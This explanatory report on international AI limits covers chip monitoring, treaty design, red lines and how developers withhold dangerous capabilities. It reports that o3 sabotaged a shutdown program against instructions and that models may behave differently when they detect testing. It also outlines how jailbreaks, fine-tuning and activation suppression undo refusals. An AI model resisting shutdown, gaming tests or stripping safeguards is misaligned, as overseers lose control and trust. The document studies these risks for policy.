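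Ownership records help locate AI chips but leave large gaps. The world has about 20.2 million leading AI chips, according to figures Koopmanschap and Barten take from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them, but matched only 15 per cent of the total to specific buildings. It searched only for the largest sites, so a full search would find more. Koopmanschap and Barten expect on the order of a million chips would still be unaccounted for.

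They acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 rests on a single analysis of public information. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. Scher and colleagues are more hopeful. Their timetable has clusters of 1,000 chips registered by day 10 and clusters of 100 by day 100. But they do not expect to register the smallest clusters until the second year, after the treaty's deadline of 120 days.

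It would be much easier to verify that companies are obeying a training limit than to verify that the governments that signed it are. Police with access to sales records, bank accounts and power bills have a good chance of finding a company's secret cluster of AI chips. If the government itself is cheating, it controls the police and the records, so outsiders have to rely on satellites, spies and defectors.

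Some critics argue that AI is already too widespread to contain. This is true of published weights, which the draft does not propose to recall, but less true of training the most capable models, which still takes thousands of specialised chips from a few suppliers. The objection would become stronger if algorithms kept improving, which is why so much of the plan depends on the research ban.

### Checking what the chips are doing

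At a declared site, inspectors would have to distinguish forbidden training from permitted uses, such as answering customers' questions. Training requires chips to exchange much more data than these uses do, at least with the algorithms of 2025. Inspectors could therefore insist on slow cables between the chips, which would allow the chips to run models but not to train large ones. They could also install cameras, measure electricity use and rerun a sample of the declared work to check that the results match. The International Atomic Energy Agency already operates more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites.

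Other parts of the plan need technology that is not yet reliable. Remote monitoring would require each chip to have a mechanism that reports the chip's location and activity and that the owner cannot disable. Today's chips have some security features, but a capable government could probably defeat them. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that robust mechanisms would take two to five years to develop, and they knew of no significant progress by late 2025. Until such mechanisms exist, inspectors would have to stay on site or confirm that the chips were switched off.

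Koopmanschap and Barten think monitored sites can be made secure because everything can be switched off. A full shutdown would also end the permitted uses, so a government would be reluctant to demand one over a minor doubt.

Even perfect monitoring of training would not restrict the use of existing models. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that running the models available at the time, without further training, probably wouldn't speed up the creation of superintelligence much. Models have become much better at AI research since then. Checking that nobody is using one to invent better algorithms would mean examining its work, which is harder and more intrusive than checking whether chips are being used for training.

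The draft's handling of secrets could also discourage countries from joining. Its technical body must give the United States and China everything it receives or generates, so it would not be the discreet third party that Coe and Vaynman suggested. Military and intelligence data centres would get lighter inspections, which would protect their secrets but make them the obvious place to cheat.

If a country suspected a secret site, it could request a challenge inspection, and the host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. But the treaty's Executive Council would have to approve each inspection unanimously, and its initial members would be the United States and China. Either could therefore block an inspection on its own territory, which an accused member of the chemical weapons treaty cannot do alone. This would make inspections least dependable against the two governments most able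 to build superintelligence, although a refusal would arouse suspicion and both countries would also run their own intelligence operations.

### How long could a pause last?

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), by the Texas A&M economist Li Gan, models why a pause between two countries might become less stable even if they can monitor each other well enough to begin it and neither side cheats.

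In Gan's main example, a follower is six months behind a leader. If the leader stopped alone, the follower would take twelve months to catch up, because it makes much of its progress by learning from the leader, and this helps less as the gap closes. Those twelve months are the leader's *response window*, the time it has to discover a secret project and restart its own before the follower catches up.

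Both countries then freeze their AI capabilities for 36 months but keep installing chips, so their computing power doubles every six months. A secret project begun in month 24 would start from the same model as one begun in month 0, but with sixteen times the computing power. Gan assumes that research speeds up with the square root of computing power, so the follower's own research would go four times as fast. The response window shrinks from 12 months at the start to 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two, although the visible gap between the countries stays the same.

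The rest of the model works out how much monitoring this requires. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 1 if they race, and 3.2 if it cheats without being stopped in time. Discovery in time leads back to a race, so a cheat who is caught gets 1. If monitors discover a secret project at an average rate of *m* per month, and the window lasts *w* months, the chance of catching it in time is 1 − e^(−mw). Complying is at least as good as cheating if

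*m* × *w* ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1) ÷ (2.5 − 1)] ≈ 0.383

Each country also loses 27*m* to monitoring. Neither will accept a loss greater than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating instead of racing, so *m* can be at most 1.5 ÷ 27, or about 0.056. At that rate, the window has to last at least 6.9 months. The window becomes shorter than this in month 18.9, and after that each country would lose more to the monitoring needed to deter cheating than it gains from the agreement.

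The date moves a long way when Gan changes the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Cannot start |
| A response takes two months to organise | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and can verify it | 25.5 |
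| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Cannot start |

Gan calls these dates conditional boundaries, not estimates of how long a treaty would last. The values that the countries are assumed to place on survival and control are not based on evidence, and changing them would change every date. The model also assumes that being overtaken during the pause is decisive, although in the main example a leader that waited for the pause to end would still reach the most advanced AI first.

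The mechanism is more useful than the date because it suggests what an agreement would have to control. The draft treaty would let its Executive Council limit the number of new AI chips each year and would forbid research into better ones. Both measures would slow the growth that shortens Gan's response window. But Gan counts only the money and effort spent on monitoring. Including the secrets that monitoring reveals would increase the burden, and cooperation would end sooner.

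Deterrence in the model also falls well short of safety. A 32 per cent chance of being caught in time is enough to deter cheating, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. That might be acceptable for most arms agreements, but Scher and colleagues think a single superintelligence could kill everyone, so they would need much more monitoring than deterrence requires.

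### How a limit would end

Governments may hesitate to accept a cap on training if they cannot see how it would end. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a paper for a July workshop in Seoul, Finke (2026) reviewed eight earlier arrangements, including the main nuclear treaties, the Washington Naval Treaty and the Paris climate agreement. None specifies what would have to happen for the whole treaty to end because it had achieved its purpose. Most only explain how a dissatisfied member can leave.

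Finke seeks a condition for ending the limit, one that would reflect the actual danger, be easy to verify, respect national sovereignty and have some precedent. No option meets all four criteria well. A fixed expiry date is clear, but companies could spend the final months preparing to race. A period without AI accidents is also easy to check, but a good record with limited models is weak evidence that more powerful ones would be safe, and someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause an accident. A council of safety experts might judge the danger better, but governments may not want to be bound by its opinion.

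Finke therefore recommends an initial term of five years. A new organisation would use that time to propose conditions for raising the cap, probably in steps. If members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. The draft treaty would instead last until its members judged the danger had passed.

The two plans also treat withdrawal differently. Finke would let a country leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. The fastest construction of a leading data centre so far took about four months, and Finke wants members to be able to respond if an outsider starts building one. The draft treaty requires twelve months' notice, and a departing country would have to surrender or destroy its large groups of chips and its advanced chip-making equipment.

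The draft's terms would protect the remaining members better if a departing country followed them. But a great power that had decided to resume AI development would be unlikely to give up its chips first. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A departing country seems more likely to comply with Finke's shorter notice period, but that period leaves the other members little time to react.

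Under both plans, the pause would last much longer than 18.9 months. In Gan's main example, a five-year agreement would fail unless monitoring became cheaper, computing power grew more slowly or the gains from cooperation increased.

### What countries would give up

The cap would prevent developers from training new general-purpose models as large as the leading ones of 2025, so the world would lose whatever benefits later models might have brought to science, medicine and economic growth. Scher and colleagues accept this, along with damage to the AI industry and the loss of America's lead. The draft's exemptions would reduce the lost benefits somewhat. Members could buy chips that outsiders could not, which gives other countries a reason to join.

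Whether that is enough depends on how likely a catastrophe is. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would justify stopping, and that no other industry could operate with such a risk. Someone who thinks the chance is far smaller, or that safety research will keep up, could reasonably decide that stopping would sacrifice too many benefits, and better verification would not settle that disagreement.

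The drafters admit that there is no political will for their treaty. Finke reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both said in early 2026 that they favoured slower development but doubted that an international agreement was feasible. Trump's warning to Xi in November about the cost of regulation suggests that the US government is not close to accepting a cap.

Scher and colleagues therefore describe a path that begins with use bans. The United States and China would first promise to avoid certain uses of AI, including being the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would then tell each other about large training runs and data centre locations, and test verification methods, before limiting what anyone could train. The Trump–Xi understanding on military decisions would fit the first stage.

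A gradual approach is more realistic, but governments could stop after the easy promises. Delay would also make the later stages harder to verify, because each year adds more chips for inspectors to find and, unless someone restricts the research, better algorithms for using them.

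## Can one dangerous capability be restrained while the rest of a model stays in use?

A cap on training would hold back every large model, including harmless ones. A narrower rule would let developers train models of any size, as long as no model helps anyone make biological weapons, copies itself without supervision or evades shutdown. This rule still restrains capability, but it covers only a few abilities and leaves people free to use the rest.

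Chinese and Western scientists proposed rules of this kind at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in Beijing in March 2024. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (IDAIS, 2024) would forbid any AI system that can copy or improve itself without human approval and help. It would also forbid systems that substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or that can carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks by themselves.

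### What the Global Call asks for

The largest campaign for such rules is the Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched in September 2025. It urged governments to agree on red lines, with ways to enforce them, by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the OPCW.

The campaign divides red lines into uses and behaviours. A red line on use limits what people may do with AI, such as mass surveillance. A red line on behaviour limits what the AI system itself can do, whoever is asking and for whatever reason. The campaign gives examples of both but leaves the final choice to negotiators. Its examples for behaviour apply at different stages:

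| Danger | What the rule would forbid | Earliest stage it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons of mass destruction | Deploying AI that helps develop them | Deployment |
| Cyberattacks | Uncontrolled release of AI agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure | Release |
| Self-copying | Developing or deploying AI that can copy or significantly improve itself without human authorisation | Development |
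| Loss of control | Developing AI that people cannot immediately shut down | Development |

A company could train a model with the first or second ability and keep it in-house, but it could not build one with the third or fourth.

The wording of a rule also determines whether a model breaks it by being able to do something or only by doing it. A model that can rent a server and install software already has many of the skills it would need to copy itself. A ban on all models that can copy themselves could therefore cover many useful ones, while a ban on the act would cover only models that do it.

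In the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, a group that included the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote that a good red line is clear, forbids something obviously unacceptable, and applies everywhere. They admitted that some of their own examples fall short. For instance, advice on weapons of mass destruction is hard to define because the same answer may be useless to a novice but valuable to a trained chemist.

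Supporters also want developers to prove before release that a model will not cross the red line, just as nuclear plant operators must prove that their plants are safe. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI website, suggests defining what is clearly acceptable and what is clearly unacceptable, then narrowing the grey area case by case. It says self-copying is easier to define than power-seeking, because an AI system that asks for more computing power may just be doing its job. But it concedes that the developers of many current language models "probably" cannot prove compliance. If applied strictly, this requirement would keep those models off the market for every purpose, which a narrow rule is meant to avoid.

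### How far governments had got by the deadline

The campaign hoped that by the end of 2026, governments would propose a UN resolution inviting negotiations on red lines, or a group of willing states would start treaty talks. By early December, governments had not agreed on a common set of red lines.

In September, 21 countries, not including the United States or China, asked for stronger international oversight of the most powerful AI (The Hague Insider, *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia*, 2026). President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). The next day, the Security Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned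 the Council against letting such talks "drift toward global governance" (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026).

Anthropic's Dario Amodei told the same meeting that governments could start with narrow agreements every country would support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also proposed systems for testing models and verifying commitments, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). The ban he gave as an example is on a use, but testing models would help enforce it before anyone is harmed.

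In November, six countries and ten companies signed a declaration in Paris. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the companies promised shutdown mechanisms and outside testing, but the signatories set no shared limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. CeSIA, a French group that helps run the Global Call campaign, said the declaration was too weak. Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres gave governments a year to develop a framework for managing AI risks, according to *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (Xinhua, 2026). Even if governments finish on time, the framework could come nearly a year after the campaign's deadline.

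### How developers hold a capability back

A developer can meet a rule of this kind by building a model without the forbidden ability, or by stopping people from using that ability in a model that has it. Most current methods only do the latter.

Removing training data comes closest to keeping an ability out of a model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained fairly small models on text filtered to remove material related to biological weapons. The models did about as well as other models on unrelated subjects. They also resisted attempts to put the knowledge back, even after further training on 300 million words and word fragments of the missing kind of text. However, they could still use dangerous information supplied in a question. A model that reasons better might also work out some of the missing facts from ordinary biology.

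Developers more often train a model to refuse dangerous requests. The knowledge stays in the weights, and people keep finding phrasings that get the model to answer. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) calls reliable refusal an unsolved technical problem.

The classifiers that companies use to enforce their usage policies add a second barrier. In tests that Anthropic published in 2025, attempts to trick a model into giving dangerous answers succeeded 86 per cent of the time without such classifiers and about 4 per cent of the time with them. A few people still got past them in a public challenge. Classifiers also block some harmless requests, and they can't stop a user from splitting a project into questions that each look innocent.

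The last method is to choose who may use the model, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. UN Today reports that about 40 technology firms and selected institutions got access. Those users could use the model's full hacking ability, so the restriction depended on choosing them well. Epoch AI concluded in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that the model was much better at exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

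Anthropic now combines these methods. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released on 9 November 2026, are the same underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. A rule about what a company offers the public could permit Fable and restrict Mythos, but a rule about what a model can do would have to treat the two alike.

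This arrangement lets a hospital's security team use abilities that Anthropic withholds from strangers, but it lets a private company decide who deserves them. Governments may object to that, or take over the decision. On 12 June, the US Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, earlier versions of the two models, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. The order covered Fable despite its safeguards, so it restrained the whole model, not just its dangerous abilities. Poorer countries have their own reason to worry. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Pakistan supported slowing the most advanced AI but warned that this "must not become a new form of gatekeeping".

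Self-copying and evading shutdown need somewhat different safeguards, because the danger comes from the model rather than a customer. Removing training data would help little, since these behaviors rely on ordinary skills such as moving files and running programs. Training can make a model less inclined to misbehave, but not reliably. In 2025, Palisade Research, a US nonprofit, found that OpenAI's o3 sometimes sabotaged a shutdown program even after testers told it to allow the shutdown. Developers also have to block models' access to their own weights, monitor what models do, and keep shutdown controls where models can't access them.

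### What happens when the weights are public

All of these methods become weaker once outsiders have the weights, whether the developer published them or someone stole them:

| Method | Does the model still have the ability? | What someone with the weights can do |
|---|---|---|
| Removing training data | Mostly not, if the knowledge is specialised | Retrain the model or supply the missing information |
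| Training refusals | Yes | Remove the refusals cheaply |
| Filtering requests | Yes | Run the model without the filter |
| Restricting access | Yes | Use the model without permission |

Patell and Guest cite two studies from 2023 and 2024 on how easily refusals can be undone. In one, researchers spent less than $200 retraining a large Llama model until it rarely refused. In the other, researchers found that refusals in 13 models depended on a single pattern of internal activity, which they could suppress without retraining.

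A rule against releasing dangerous abilities would therefore have to treat open models more strictly. Companies that sell access to their models could comply by using good filters, but those that publish weights would have to show that the ability is absent and hard to restore. Companies that publish weights might have to stop releasing their best models this way.

Clement Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, opposes moving in that direction. He told the Security Council that the biggest risk is an "asymmetry of powerful AI" between attackers and defenders, and between a few companies or countries and everyone else (Xinhua). Open models let defenders everywhere look for weaknesses in their own systems. This argument is strong for hacking, where the skills used to attack a system can also repair it, but weaker for biological weapons, because a vaccine takes much longer to distribute than a software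 update.

### What a test can show

A rule about what a model can do needs a capability evaluation and a threshold. Testers start with a threat, such as a novice trying to make a known pathogen, and choose tasks the novice would have to complete. They often switch off refusals and filters, which would otherwise hide some of what the model can do. They then compare the results with what people achieve without the model, and set the threshold above which the rule applies.

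Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic gave people up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 per cent on average, while those who also had the model scored 63 per cent. The groups were small, and participants only wrote plans. Anthropic decided it could not rule out a serious danger and released the model with stricter safeguards.

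Such a test can show that an ability exists, but not how much harm will follow. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that harm also depends on who the attackers are and how well their targets are defended. Their paper, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, finds that most thresholds are still qualitative. Phrases such as "meaningful uplift" identify a danger without specifying how much help is too much, so two regulators could test the same model and disagree. The researchers also expect that it will become harder to find out what attackers could do without AI, the baseline for measuring how much AI helps.

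Passing a test for dangerous capabilities is weaker evidence than failing one. A model that completes a dangerous task has the ability to do it, but one that doesn't might still succeed with a better prompt, extra tools or a little more training. Models now often detect signs that they are being tested, so they may behave differently in a test than in use.

Testers can also miss a dangerous capability by chance. Suppose a model can complete a dangerous task once in every thousand attempts. If testers try 300 times, the probability that they never see it succeed is 0.999³⁰⁰, or 74 per cent. A user who tries 3,000 times has a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. This is most worrying for hacking, because a program can check at once whether an attack worked. Someone trying to make a pathogen might have to do a laboratory experiment to find out which of a thousand answers was right.

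Developers can allow for these errors by applying safeguards well before a model reaches the threshold, as Anthropic did with Opus 4. This makes the rule safer but also restrains some models that lack the dangerous ability.

### Proving it to a rival

A government that wanted to reassure another country would have to prove even more. Patell and Guest consider a future in which the United States develops much more powerful AI than its rivals. The rivals might attack first, fearing that the United States would use this advantage to threaten their survival. To reassure them, the United States could guarantee that its AI lacks the most threatening abilities, such as designing revolutionary weapons, or that the AI would refuse to use them, even on the government's orders.

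A rival would have to believe that every powerful American model it knew about met the guarantee, and that no others existed. Inspecting the known models could show the rival how to build better ones, and ruling out unknown models would require tracking chips across the country. A guarantee that a model would refuse certain requests would be especially fragile, because the United States could retrain the model after it passed inspection.

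Even a model guaranteed to refuse to design weapons could make scientific discoveries that people use to design them, or help build a successor without the restriction. Patell and Guest discuss making each model pass the guarantee on to the next, but they warn that this could be dangerous. Many safety researchers think people must be able to correct an AI system's goals, and a restriction designed to resist removal would make that harder. The same technique could also make a badly chosen or malicious rule permanent.

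They are more hopeful about partial reassurance. A rival that doubts that AI could give any country such an advantage, or that the United States would use it this way, would need less proof to decide against an attack. Diplomacy, published rules for how models should behave, and limits built into chips might together be enough, although the chip technology could take several years to develop.

Some red lines would need less proof of compliance because governments have little reason to cross them. No government wants its own AI to escape control, so each would want to prevent unsupervised self-copying even if nobody else were checking. In the earlier deterrence model, a government would gain little by deliberately breaking such a rule. Carelessness is the greater danger, since a government afraid of falling behind may skip tests it would otherwise insist on.

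### Why AI researchers are divided

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025. Twenty of them considered automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They still disagreed over whether red lines for it were a good idea.

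One difficulty is deciding where to put the line. A forecasting researcher said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger. Suppose a rule forbade any model that scored above 90 per cent on a set of AI research tasks. Inspectors could check the score easily, but a model might reach 95 per cent and still need people to choose its experiments. Another might score 80 per cent and be better at the parts of research the test did not cover. A rule against uncontrolled self-improvement would describe the danger better but give inspectors little to measure. Schelling's argument explains why rivals find simple limits easier to keep, but a simple limit can still be in the wrong place.

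Some of the researchers also doubted that anyone could enforce a red line. One said verifying compliance would be "a nightmare", and others feared that enforcement would require authoritarian control or unjustifiable surveillance. They also worried that a line could be set too early, blocking useful work, or too late to be of any use. A former researcher at a leading company called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Such a rule can't respond to circumstances, but everyone can see what it requires.

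Almost all the researchers favoured more transparency, such as compulsory reports on how far a company has automated its research. These reports would help outsiders notice a danger but would not stop a company from continuing. They would matter more if the most capable models stayed in-house, and 17 of the 25 researchers expected companies or governments to increasingly keep such models for internal use.

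Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and Field and colleagues did not choose them at random. The study is therefore better evidence of why researchers disagree than of how many hold each view. The interviews also took place before the rapid progress of 2026.

### Do dangerous abilities come with general ones?

One argument for restraining single capabilities is that much of the technology stays in use. A company can sell a model to translators, programmers and doctors while withholding help with pathogens. Governments that reject a cap on training might accept this, because few want that help to be widely available. A narrow rule can also cover a small biology model that falls well below any compute threshold. Unlike most use bans, it lets regulators act before anyone is harmed.

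The main argument against relying on such rules is that dangerous abilities often appear as a side effect of general improvement. UN Today reports that Anthropic did not specifically train Mythos Preview to hack and that its ability came from better reasoning. Patell and Guest expect other threatening abilities to emerge in the same way, so developers would have to keep finding and suppressing them instead of just leaving them out. A list of forbidden abilities would also miss any that nobody had thought to test.

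This problem is more serious for some abilities than for others. Making a biological weapon takes specialised knowledge, materials and laboratory skill, so removing some training data and refusing certain questions can meaningfully reduce the risk while leaving most of the model useful. Hacking is harder to separate, because defenders need the same skill. Self-improvement may be the hardest. One researcher whom Field and colleagues interviewed expected that a model that was very good at programming would need little extra work to become very good at AI research. Removing a model's ability to do AI research would probably also damage its programming ability, which is one of the main things customers pay for.
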